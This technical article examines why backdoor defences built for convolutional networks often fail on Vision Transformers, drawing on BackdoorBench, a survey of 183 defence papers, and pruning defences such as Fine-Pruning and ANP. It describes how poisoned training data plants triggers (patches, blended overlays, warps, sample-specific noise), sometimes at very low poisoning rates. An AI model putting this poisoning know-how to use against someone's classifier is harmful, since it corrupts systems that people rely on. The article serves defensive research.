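# Why defences against backdoors in convolutional networks often fail to transfer to Vision Transformers

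## Backdoors, defences and the two kinds of image classifier

A backdoor in an image classifier is hidden behaviour that appears only when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The classifier then predicts a class that an attacker chose in advance, called the target class. It works as users expect on other images. The first such attacks on neural networks date from 2017. Researchers have since proposed well over a hundred defences, most of them designed and tuned on convolutional networks (CNNs), which were then the standard design for image recognition. The Vision Transformer (ViT), a newer design, arrived in 2020, and many of the older defences work less well on it. To understand why, one needs to know how a backdoor gets into a model, what defenders can do about it, how researchers score the result, and how each kind of network processes an image.

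### Planting a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a network that reads traffic signs for a car. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. Their dataset had 8,612 images of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They pasted the square onto copies of some stop-sign images, relabelled those copies "speed limit", and trained the network on the original and altered images together. The attack doesn't require changing the training procedure, because a network lowers its error by learning whatever predicts the labels, and in the poisoned set a yellow square on a stop sign predicts "speed limit".

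The backdoored network labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on clean images would have found very little wrong. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

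The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger. Experiments often set it at 10%, but attacks can succeed at far lower rates. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues added 57 photographs of faces with superimposed sunglasses to a face-recognition set of around 600,000 images, roughly one in ten thousand, and the trigger then worked more than 90% of the time. Their attacker knew nothing about the model and could only add images to the training data. Other attacks assume much more access, and in some the attacker runs the whole training process and hands over the finished model.

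### Kinds of trigger

The yellow sticker is a patch trigger, which replaces a small region of the image and leaves the rest unchanged. The attack that uses it is called BadNets, like the paper, and is still the usual baseline.

Chen and colleagues also tried a less conspicuous trigger, now known as Blended, which mixes a whole second picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, faintly into the original. The triggered image is $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $x$ is the original image, $k$ is the overlay and $\alpha$ is the mixing ratio. At a ratio of 0.1, a pixel of brightness 200 under an overlay pixel of brightness 50 becomes 185, which is easy to miss.

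A warped trigger bends the image slightly without adding any content. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) shifted the pixels of each image by the same small, smooth displacement. People who inspected the images misjudged 28% of them, against 7.4% for a patch trigger. At first the networks learned the pixel-level artefacts left by warping instead of the warp itself, which made the backdoor easy to find. Nguyen and Tran therefore also trained on images with other, random warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp would set off the backdoor.

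All these attacks alter every image in the same way. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack, SSBA, that varies the trigger from image to image. It uses a separate network to hide a short text string in each image as faint noise, and the noise depends on the image, so no two poisoned images carry the same pattern. Li, Li and colleagues argued that earlier defences had worked largely because poisoned images shared a trigger. A defender can find a yellow square by searching for one pattern that makes the network classify any image as a speed limit, but the search fails if no such pattern exists.

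Researchers classify some triggers differently. A fixed warp changes pixel values differently in every image, so *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts it as sample-specific, while *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) groups it with blended overlays. For Vision Transformers, a coarser division into patch triggers and distributed triggers is often more useful. Distributed triggers, which include overlays, warps and hidden noise, spread over the whole image.

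### When a defence acts

If the car maker suspects a backdoor, its options depend on what stage it has reached and what it has available.

If training has not begun, the defender has the poisoned dataset and can try to find and remove the stickered images. Most methods also need a small set of images known to be clean, for comparison. A defence that acts during training uses the same poisoned data but needs control of the training run, and tries to produce a clean model despite the poisoned images. For example, it can use the fact that the error on poisoned images tends to fall at a different speed from the error on clean ones.

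Often the company has bought the model and never sees the training data. It then needs a defence that works on the weights after training. These defences usually also need some clean images, though a few need only the weights. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 defence papers, classifies nearly 60% of the defences as post-training and 33% as acting during training. Some post-training methods, called pruning defences, delete the parts of the network that seem responsible for the backdoor. Others use fine-tuning, which continues training on clean images, to try to make the network forget the trigger.

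Plain fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a CNN that had been backdoored with a blended trigger, using 5% of the clean training images for 100 passes. The trigger worked on 97.71% of test images before fine-tuning and 82.22% afterwards. They suggest that the network already fits the clean images well, so the error signal is tiny and the weights barely move.

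Finally, the company can leave the model as it is and screen the pictures that reach it on the road. A defence at prediction time needs the running model, the incoming image and usually a few clean images. It either rejects a suspicious picture or tries to recover the right answer despite the trigger.

### Scoring a defence

Three rates describe a model before and after a defence is applied. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images the model assigns to the target class; a defence should lower it. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images the model classifies correctly, and a defence should preserve it. Recovered accuracy, which Wu and colleagues call robust accuracy, is the share of triggered images the model assigns to their true class.

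ASR and recovered accuracy can add up to much less than 100%, but never more. If a repaired network classifies the stickered stop sign as a warning sign, the attack has failed, but the car still does not stop. Wu and colleagues found that this shortfall grew with the number of classes in the dataset, which makes sense because an image can be misclassified in more ways.

Many comparisons condense the first two rates into one number, the defence effectiveness rate (DER), which Zhu and colleagues introduced and BackdoorBench adopted:

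$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{fall in ASR}) - \max(0,\ \text{fall in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

DER runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In an invented example, a backdoored model starts with an ASR of 97% and a clean accuracy of 84.6%. One defence brings these down to 51% and 80%, so its DER is (0.46 − 0.046 + 1)/2 = 0.707. Another brings them down to 0% and 10%, for a DER of (0.97 − 0.746 + 1)/2 = 0.612. Both scores look respectable, but neither defence is good enough to rely on. The first leaves the trigger working on about half the images, and the second removes the backdoor by ruining the classifier's accuracy.

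A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5, so scores should be judged against that baseline. If neither rate moves, both falls are zero and the formula returns (0 − 0 + 1)/2. In the CNN experiments of Zhu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one defence left both rates unchanged against three of the ten attacks and scored 0.50 each time. Another defence scored 0.81 against one attack by cutting the ASR from 97.87% to zero, although clean accuracy fell from 84.49% to 48.06%. A DER therefore has to be read beside the raw rates. It also has no term for recovered accuracy, so it would not reflect the stop sign that became a warning sign.

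### One image through a convolutional network

In this example, a CNN receives the photograph of the stickered stop sign as 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The CNN is PreAct-ResNet18, which several of these studies use and which follows a design by He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*.

A convolutional network is built from filters, which are small blocks of learned weights that typically cover 3 by 3 positions. The network slides each filter across the image and computes a weighted sum of the values under it at each position. The resulting map of where the filter's pattern occurs is called a channel. Since the same weights apply at every position, a filter that responds to yellow corners will respond to the sticker wherever it is on the sign. Each layer has many filters and so produces many channels, and each filter in the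 next layer takes all of them as input. Successive layers combine edges and patches of colour into shapes, and shapes into parts of objects. The last convolutional layer of PreAct-ResNet18 has 512 channels. The network averages each channel over all positions, and a final layer turns the 512 averages into a score for each class.

Gu and colleagues looked for the backdoor inside their own traffic-sign network, a different CNN. They found no first-layer filter devoted to the sticker, but in the last convolutional layer they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons in that layer. If a backdoor sits in a few such groups, deleting them is an obvious repair, and most pruning defences work by deleting channels.

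Between convolutions the network rescales its channels by batch normalisation, a method from Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*. For a value $x$ in a given channel the result is

$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns. (A small constant inside $\sigma$ guards against division by zero.) During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the batch of images then passing through. Afterwards the network uses fixed values gathered over the training data, the same ones at every position of the channel. A finished CNN of this type thus contains, for every channel, a record of how strongly that channel responded in training, poisoned images included. A defender can read it without running a single image through the network.

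A block of layers in a ResNet applies convolutions $F$ to its input $x$ and adds the result to $x$, so its output is $x + F(x)$. Except where a few blocks change the size of the feature maps, a deep layer therefore holds the sum of what all the earlier blocks have added.

### The same image through a Vision Transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT by applying a design for text to images with as few changes as possible. Most backdoor experiments use ViT-B/16, where "B" stands for the base size and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels.

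The model first cuts the stop sign image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A 224 × 224 image gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in total. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a learned linear map turns these into a vector of length 768, the token for that patch. The two lengths match by coincidence in this size of model. The model then puts one extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence, which brings the total to 197, and adds to each token a learned vector that marks its position.

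A patch trigger and a distributed trigger already look quite different at this point. Li and colleagues used a square 20 pixels wide as the patch trigger in their comparisons. On a 224-pixel image, the square overlaps four to nine of the 196 patches, depending on its position on the grid, while an overlay covers all of them.

The list then passes through 12 layers, each with two steps. If $z$ is the list of tokens that enters a layer, the layer computes

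$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

where LN is layer normalisation. The attention step moves information between tokens. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors; the better the query of one token matches the key of another, the more of the other's value it takes in. ViT-B/16 does this 12 times in parallel in every layer, with separate weights, in units called heads. The MLP, a small two-layer network with 3,072 hidden units, then works on each token separately. Attention has no built-in preference for neighbours, so a token in one corner of the sign can draw on the opposite corner in the very first layer. In a CNN such influence has to travel outwards through many small filters.

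Both steps add their output to each token's existing vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and every attention step and every MLP reads from it and writes to it. It keeps the same 768 coordinates from the first layer to the last. The ResNet above also has a running sum, but that sum is a stack of maps laid out like an image. The maps shrink and change in number through the network, and the convolutions read them through small windows.

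After the twelfth layer the model takes the class token alone, normalises it, and computes the class scores from its 768 numbers. The yellow square can change the prediction only if attention carries information about it from the tokens it touches to the class token. (Some later transformers for images, such as Swin, have no class token.)

Layer normalisation does a similar job to batch normalisation. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) proposed computing the mean and standard deviation from a single input, in the same way during and after training. In a ViT, they are computed across the 768 numbers of one token. As with batch normalisation, the model stores a learned scale and shift, but it doesn't store a mean or standard deviation. If a trigger doubled every number in a token's vector, layer normalisation would therefore cancel the change. Batch normalisation in a trained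 CNN uses the stored mean and standard deviation, so a trigger that doubled the values in a channel would still produce an unusually strong response.

People also train the two differently. The design of a CNN builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means much the same wherever it occurs. A ViT has to learn nearly all of this from examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet without strong regularisation were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable ResNets, but matched or beat them when trained on 14 million to 300 million images. People therefore usually take a ViT that someone has already trained on a very large collection of images and fine-tune it for their own task.

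### The question

ViTs are still vulnerable to backdoor attacks. Doan and colleagues poisoned several networks of both kinds on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, after giving them all the same large-scale pre-training. The patch trigger reached an ASR of 96.46% on a ViT and 94.33% on ResNet18, and the warp reached 99.74% on both. But *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026), which used ready-made models from BackdoorBench, reports that some ViTs with a poisoning rate of 1% reached an ASR of only about 40 to 70%, and that one attack, which uses a low-frequency pattern, never exceeded 5%. Low ASRs also complicate the scoring, because even a perfect defence against an attack that succeeds 5% of the time cannot get a DER above 0.525.

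Once a backdoor has been successfully planted in a ViT, it is often hard to remove. Karayalçin and colleagues state that existing defences work well on convolutional models but much less well on ViTs. Why does a defence that removes a backdoor from a convolutional network so often fail on a ViT, when the data, the trigger and the target class can all be the same?

The literature suggests three explanations. The first is that the defences act on components that a ViT does not have, such as convolutional channels and stored batch statistics. The second is that a ViT represents the trigger differently, as a direction spread over many coordinates of the residual stream, so even a defence adapted to transformers would miss the trigger if it looked for a few responsible units. The third is that much of the gap comes from how the comparison is made, because the ViTs were trained differently and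 the defences are run on them with settings that their designers chose for CNNs.

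## How large the gap is: BackdoorBench and a survey of 183 defence papers

Two large projects have run the same defences on CNNs and on a ViT. BackdoorBench is the better known, and people usually cite it for the gap. It is several times larger than the other project, but its paper is mostly about CNNs. Abad and colleagues ran the other project alongside their review of 183 defence papers. They tested fewer combinations and compared the architectures directly.

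### The BackdoorBench grid

Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences. The attacks include the patch, overlay, warp and hidden-noise triggers described above. The defences include plain fine-tuning, several pruning methods and several filters for the training data. Wu and colleagues planted each attack at poisoning rates of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10% on four datasets: CIFAR-10, GTSRB (traffic signs), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes).

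The four networks were PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16. VGG19-BN is an older CNN with batch normalisation but no residual connections. ConvNeXt-tiny is a CNN from 2022 with several features taken from transformers, including layer normalisation.

Testing every combination would take 12 × 16 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 15,360 runs. Wu and colleagues report 11,492, so 3,868 are missing, about a quarter of the grid. The main text does not list the missing runs, and the sentence that should give the total omits the number, reading "Totally we have pairs of evaluations". The 2025 journal version gives the same total.

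Some runs are probably missing because some defences cannot work on certain networks. Three pruning methods, ANP, EP and BNP, need information from batch normalisation layers, which ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-tiny do not have. Each defence accounts for 240 runs per network (12 attacks, five rates, four datasets), so leaving these three out on both networks would remove 1,440 runs.

Other runs are impossible because two of the attacks, SIG and LC, never change a label, so they can only poison images that already belong to the target class. A single class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet, so neither attack can poison a larger share of those datasets. This rules out up to 640 runs, 60 of which are already counted in the 1,440. Together, the two reasons account for up to 2,020 runs, a little over half of those missing.

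The other missing runs cannot all be ViT runs either. ViT-B/16 has 3,840 places in the grid, fewer than the number missing, so some CNN runs would be absent even if Wu and colleagues had tested no defence on ViT-B/16. Crashed or unfinished runs are a plausible cause.

The true shortfall may also be larger than 3,868. Wu and colleagues announced 8,000 pairs for the benchmark's first edition in 2022, from eight attacks, nine defences, five rates, five models and four datasets. Those numbers multiply to 7,200, and they reach 8,000 only if each attack without any defence also counts as a pair. If the later total was counted the same way, the full grid has 16,320 places and 4,828 are empty.

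The missing results affect how to measure the gap. A pruning defence that needs batch normalisation fails to transfer to a ViT because it cannot run there, but it gets no score, so an average over the defences that did run would make ViTs look easier to defend than they are. Counting every missing run as a failure would make ViTs look harder to defend than they are, since some of the attacks in those runs were not possible. A fair comparison has to use the same defences on both networks and report separately how many could not run.

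### What Wu and colleagues report about ViTs

The paper's main charts all show results for PreAct-ResNet18 at a 5% poisoning rate. One plots clean accuracy against ASR, another plots recovered accuracy against ASR, and a heat map gives the DER for each attack and defence. On this CNN, most defences lower the ASR without a large loss of clean accuracy.

Even there, the results are uneven. Most defences remove the BadNets patch easily, but most have a low DER against the blended overlay on all four datasets. Most also have a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets. In an earlier version of the paper, Wu and colleagues singled out ANP as strong on the small datasets and much weaker on Tiny ImageNet. They also judged two early data filters, activation clustering and spectral signatures, quite ineffective on every dataset. Before attributing a defence's failure on a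 ViT to the architecture, one therefore has to check that the defence works on a CNN under the same conditions.

Those conditions include the poisoning rate, which can greatly affect results. ABL, a defence that acts during training, sets aside the images whose error falls fastest and later makes the network unlearn them. Wu and colleagues ran it against the LC attack on CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the 500 images it set aside were all clean, so unlearning them could not remove the backdoor. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned. Comparing a CNN at one rate with a ViT at the other could therefore produce a large gap that has nothing to do with architecture, or hide a real one.

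The paper's section on architecture leaves out the ViT. It compares PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN and ConvNeXt-tiny under five attacks and measures how well the attacks work without any defence. Wu and colleagues also examined the neurons in the three networks. For each neuron, they took the images that activated it most strongly from a set in which half were poisoned, and recorded what share of those images carried the trigger. They then kept the highest share in each layer.

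These scores closely followed the ASR. They were much less stable in VGG19-BN, the only one of the three networks without residual connections. Wu and colleagues suggest that residual connections may amplify a backdoor as it passes through the network. ViTs also have residual connections, so the idea could apply to them, but Wu and colleagues present it as a preliminary observation from three CNNs.

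For ViT-B/16 the main text gives only the clean accuracy after ordinary training, with no attack and no defence. The ViT is ahead of PreAct-ResNet18 on every dataset:

| Dataset | PreAct-ResNet18 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.65% | 96.56% |
| GTSRB | 98.11% | 98.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.97% | 84.59% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.81% | 76.98% |

Before any defence is applied, the ViT is 19 points more accurate than the CNN on Tiny ImageNet. If a defence reduced both networks to 50% accuracy, the CNN would lose about 8 points and the ViT about 27, so the ViT would have a worse DER.

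Wu and colleagues refer readers to a supplement and an online leaderboard for the full results. The main text does not give numbers for both ViT-B/16 and PreAct-ResNet18 under the same dataset, attack, poisoning rate and defence, so readers cannot measure the gap from it.

The claim that BackdoorBench shows such a gap comes from Karayalçin and colleagues. Their introduction cites the benchmark and links to the CIFAR-100 page of its leaderboard in a footnote, but gives no numbers. The claim is their reading of that page, and Wu and colleagues do not make it in the main text of the BackdoorBench paper.

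Karayalçin and colleagues know these models well from their own experiments, and the reading may well be right, but it needs some care because some of the benchmark's ViTs never fully learned their backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues excluded every model with an ASR below 90% from their main averages. Unless the leaderboard results are filtered the same way, part of the gap will come from attacks that never worked. A matched comparison should not be hard to make, since BackdoorBench offers backdoored models for download with their poisoned training and test images.

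### The survey and its experiments

Almost all of the 183 papers reviewed by Abad and colleagues come from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. A problem with ViTs could go unnoticed for so long because these papers tested defences on a narrow range of models and datasets. Most papers test a defence on one to three types of model, usually a version of ResNet. More than 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers use ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

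The ViT family is the third most common group of models in the survey, after ResNet and VGG, but Abad and colleagues call transformers largely unexplored in this field.

In the survey, about 48% of the defence papers at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported clean accuracy. More reported the attack success rate (ASR), roughly 65% and 80% respectively. If a paper gives only the ASR, a defence that removes the backdoor but ruins the classifier's accuracy on clean images could look excellent.

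For their own experiments, Abad and colleagues chose 16 defences (15 according to some passages in the paper) that had working public code and covered the main approaches. They tested them on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using three CNNs (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and ViT-B/16. The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor, which adds the same faint pattern, computed to mislead the network, to every image, and Narcissus, which leaves all labels unchanged. They used poisoning rates of 0.5, 1, 5 and 20%, and also did a set of runs without poison.

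The study included more than 3,000 experiments, and the 2,798 successful ones in the main comparison took over 170 days of computing time. Every defence ran with the default settings in its published code. The authors think this probably made several defences look worse than they could be.

The results, grouped by architecture and averaged over attacks and poisoning rates, differ a good deal from one dataset to the next.

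### Small images: MNIST and CIFAR-100

On MNIST, the problem with the ViT is clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues report that it stayed high on the CNNs under the defences, but many of the same defences reduced it significantly on ViT-B/16. The undefended ViT classified 98% of the digits correctly, only about one point below the CNNs, so the defences caused the loss. Such a loss is a bad sign on so easy a dataset. The comparison rests on three attacks, because AdvDoor and Narcissus never exceeded an ASR of 6% on MNIST with any network.

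The clearest case of a backdoor surviving on the ViT is on CIFAR-100, with the defence Trap and Replace. This defence tries to confine the backdoor to a small part of the network during training, then replaces that part with a new one trained on clean images. On DenseNet-121, it left an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 7%, with a clean accuracy of about 63%. On ViT-B/16, clean accuracy stayed relatively high, but the ASR was still about 51%.

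Without a defence, the five attacks were about equally strong on the two networks, with a mean ASR of 75% on DenseNet-121 and 77% on ViT-B/16. Trap and Replace therefore lowered mean ASR by 68 points on DenseNet-121 and by 26 on ViT-B/16. Its DER, calculated from these averages, is about 0.79 on DenseNet-121. On ViT-B/16 it is at most about 0.63, which assumes no loss of clean accuracy.

The similar totals conceal a different mix of attacks, however:

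| Undefended ASR on CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Blended | 49.6% | 99.5% |
| WaNet | 45.3% | 45.5% |
| AdvDoor | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Narcissus | 82.4% | 47.2% |

The Blended overlay worked twice as well on the ViT as on DenseNet-121, while Narcissus worked much less well on the ViT. If Trap and Replace had no effect on overlays in either network, Blended alone would add about 20 points to the ViT's average and 10 to DenseNet's, because the attacker had planted it more successfully in the ViT. That could explain only 10 of the 44 points between the two results.

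An average of 51% is also hard to interpret. Every trigger may still have worked on about half the images, or the defence may have stopped some attacks completely and done nothing against others. The difference matters when choosing a defence, because a maker of traffic-sign readers who worries mainly about stickers, for example, would want to know how well it worked against patches.

Abad and colleagues take the result as a sign that Trap and Replace is tuned to CNNs. Their numbers fit that explanation, but they did not test it by retuning the defence for the ViT. They also call the defence unstable on networks other than DenseNet-121, so its good result on that network is not typical of CNNs.

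Results also vary somewhat by chance. In one experiment repeated ten times, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a BadNets poisoning rate of 0.5%, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated strongly between runs for more than half of them. Averaging over many attacks and poisoning rates should remove some of this variation, and a difference of 44 points is too large to dismiss as noise. A difference of 5 or 10 points between two architectures would be much weaker evidence of a real gap.

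The paper's text discusses matched CIFAR-100 figures only for Trap and Replace, but it reports that ViT-B/16 was the weakest of the four networks on that dataset for many defences. On the CNNs, the best overall results came from NAD, which fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images and then trains the original to imitate the copy. NAD still left an attack success rate (ASR) of around 25%, with clean accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s.

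A separate test used Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN only to detect backdoors, not to repair the models. With ten poisoned models on MNIST and CIFAR-100, these methods did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other architectures. The others include two more CNNs, so this looks more like an advantage for the network that researchers use most than a divide between CNNs and ViTs.

### Large images: ImageNet-1K

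On ImageNet-1K, most of the defences failed on all four networks, so the gap between CNNs and ViTs nearly disappears. The exception was Metasift, which selects a subset of images that it classifies as clean from a suspect dataset, so that the defender can train on those. It left an ASR of at most 1% and a clean accuracy of roughly 66 to 80% on all four architectures. Undefended networks had a clean accuracy of 64 to 82% under the same attacks, so Metasift reduced accuracy little or not at all. Abad and colleagues single out ViT-B/16 with Metasift as the most usable combination on this dataset.

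Metasift's results on CIFAR-100 were among the worst in the study, which weakens the case for using it with a ViT. The figures below are averages over all the attacks and all four architectures at a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9% | 53.3% | 11.0% | 14.4% |
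| NAD | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| PDB | 22.0% | 62.2% | no result | no result |
| I-BAU | 25.9% | 38.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| BadExpert | 87.9% | 82.2% | 69.0% | 76.9% |
| Spectral Signatures | 79.6% | 55.0% | 97.7% | 15.5% |

(PDB plants a harmless backdoor of the defender's own to override the attacker's; I-BAU searches for small changes to an image that act like a trigger and trains the network to ignore them; BadExpert screens images at prediction time; Spectral Signatures removes outliers from the training data.)

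Metasift's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 12.6% even with no poisoned data, while the undefended networks averaged about 80%, so the attacks don't explain the low accuracy. The number of images that remain after sifting may be a factor, since the network learns only from those. With the same four architectures, Metasift was close to perfect on one dataset and useless on another, a larger difference than the one between DenseNet-121 and the ViT under Trap and Replace.

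Some of the ASRs in the table are very weak evidence about backdoors. NAD's clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K is 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. A network that puts every image in the same class has an ASR of 100% if that is the target class and 0% otherwise. A few such networks could therefore average 50% without any of them responding to a trigger. I-BAU's ASR of 4.4% is also weak evidence of success, because the repaired classifiers were right less than 2% of the time.

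PDB, one of the two best defences on the smaller datasets, has no ImageNet-1K result because it did not finish within ten hours. The range of attacks is also narrower on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-100. AdvDoor and Narcissus hardly worked there, with an ASR below 2% on every network, so Metasift's success was only against patches, overlays and warps.

### What "often fail" means

Defences thus fail on ViTs in two ways. On MNIST, the usual failure is damage to the classifier, as many defences reduce clean accuracy much more on ViT-B/16 than on the CNNs. On CIFAR-100, the best-documented failure is a backdoor that survives the defence, as it did under Trap and Replace. A car maker would notice a damaged classifier at once by testing the repaired network on ordinary signs, but that test would not reveal a surviving backdoor, because the network still classifies clean images well.

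The evidence for a gap is strongest on these small datasets, where at least some defences work on CNNs. It does not support the claim that defences fail on ViTs in general, given Metasift's results on ImageNet-1K, and most defences fail on CNNs too on that dataset. The size of the gap for a typical defence remains uncertain. The gap for Trap and Replace is 44 points of ASR, but this is one defence on one dataset, and the comparison uses the CNN on which it did best.

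None of the 16 defences that Abad and colleagues tested works mainly by pruning channels, so their results cannot show how well such defences work on a ViT. The results do show that a defence can run in full on a ViT, with every part it needs, and still leave the trigger working on about half the images.

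## First explanation: the defences act on parts that a Vision Transformer lacks

The simplest explanation for the gap is that many defences inspect or delete parts of a convolutional network that a ViT does not have. This explanation fits pruning defences best. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the defender multiplies each output channel of each convolutional layer by a mask, a number between 0 and 1. A mask of 0 deletes the channel. The procedure assumes that a small set of channels produces the backdoor. The defences differ in how they find that set, and five of them show where the method uses a convolutional part and whether it could work without one.

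### Fine-Pruning: the least active channels

Gu and colleagues had found neurons that responded to the trigger but not to clean images. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) turned this finding into a defence. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. They then delete channels one by one, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount. Finally, they fine-tune the pruned network on clean images.

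The first channels the defender removes respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so removing them changes nothing. The next channels respond only to the trigger, and removing them makes the ASR collapse. In the experiments, the defender had to remove 68 to 82% of the layer's channels to reach this point. If the defender continues, clean accuracy starts to fall.

When accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 4%, pruning alone cut the ASR from 99% to 0% on a face-recognition network, from 77% to 13% on a spoken-digit network, and from 98% to 35% on a traffic-sign network. Adding fine-tuning lowered the ASR to 2% for spoken digits and 29% for traffic signs. Any wrong answer counted as a success for the traffic-sign attack, which makes it harder to stop. Fine-tuning without pruning left the traffic-sign ASR at 92%. Clean images do not activate the backdoor neurons, so training on them hardly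 changes those neurons' weights.

Fine-Pruning's ranking step is designed for the last convolutional layer of a network. The only operation in a ViT that amounts to a convolution is the linear map that turns patches into tokens at the start of the network. *PASTA* (2026), which presents an attack on ViTs, therefore calls Fine-Pruning "not applicable to ViTs". That claim is too strong, because the ranking only needs units with an average activation, and the 3,072 hidden units in each MLP of ViT-B/16 have one. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies Fine-Pruning to the adapter of a model that handles both images and text, and ranks the neurons there in the same way.

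The activation function causes a less obvious difficulty. The networks in the 2018 experiments used ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for any negative input, so an average near zero means that a channel is idle. The MLPs in a ViT use GELU, whose output dips to about −0.17 for slightly negative inputs and approaches zero for very negative ones. Pruning from the lowest average upwards would therefore remove units with negative average outputs before idle units, whose averages are near zero. A defender could rank units by absolute value instead, but that would be a somewhat different defence. Liu and colleagues warned that they had tested only CNNs with ReLU and could not be sure that the method would work on other networks.

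### ANP: the neurons that are easiest to disturb

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for sensitive neurons instead of idle ones. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) multiplied each neuron's weights and biases by numbers close to 1, chosen to make the network misclassify clean images. Backdoored networks failed more easily than clean ones, and most of their errors assigned images to the target class, although no image carried a trigger. Small changes to the weights and biases can evidently activate the backdoor neurons by themselves.

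ANP uses this to learn one mask per neuron:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\ b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss on clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, $m$ holds the masks of the $n$ neurons, and $\odot$ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by the number for that neuron. The inner maximum finds the most harmful changes $\delta$ and $\xi$ no larger than $\epsilon$. The outer minimum lowers the masks of the neurons that make this harm possible, while the term weighted by $\alpha$ protects clean accuracy. All masks start at 1. In each round, the defender draws random changes, takes one step to make them more harmful, and then takes one to improve the masks. At the end, the defender deletes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold.

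With 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, ANP cut the attack success rate of BadNets on ResNet-18 from 99.97% to 0.45%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.73% to 90.20%. So few images are enough because ANP learns one mask per neuron, and ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons, compared with 11 million weights.

The formula contains no convolution, and Wu and Wang define the method on a fully connected network. If batch normalisation follows a neuron's weighted sum and takes its mean and standard deviation from the current batch, multiplying the weights and the bias by the same factor has no effect, because the normalisation divides the factor out. Wu and Wang therefore moved the changes and the masks to the scale and shift of the batch normalisation layer. *TARE* (2026), a study of how much defences reduce accuracy, describes such an implementation, with a mask and a perturbation on every batch normalisation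 layer. This implementation has nothing to mask in a ViT, which has no batch normalisation layers.

A ViT's MLP has no normalisation between the first linear map and the GELU, so the cancellation does not arise and the original formula would still apply.

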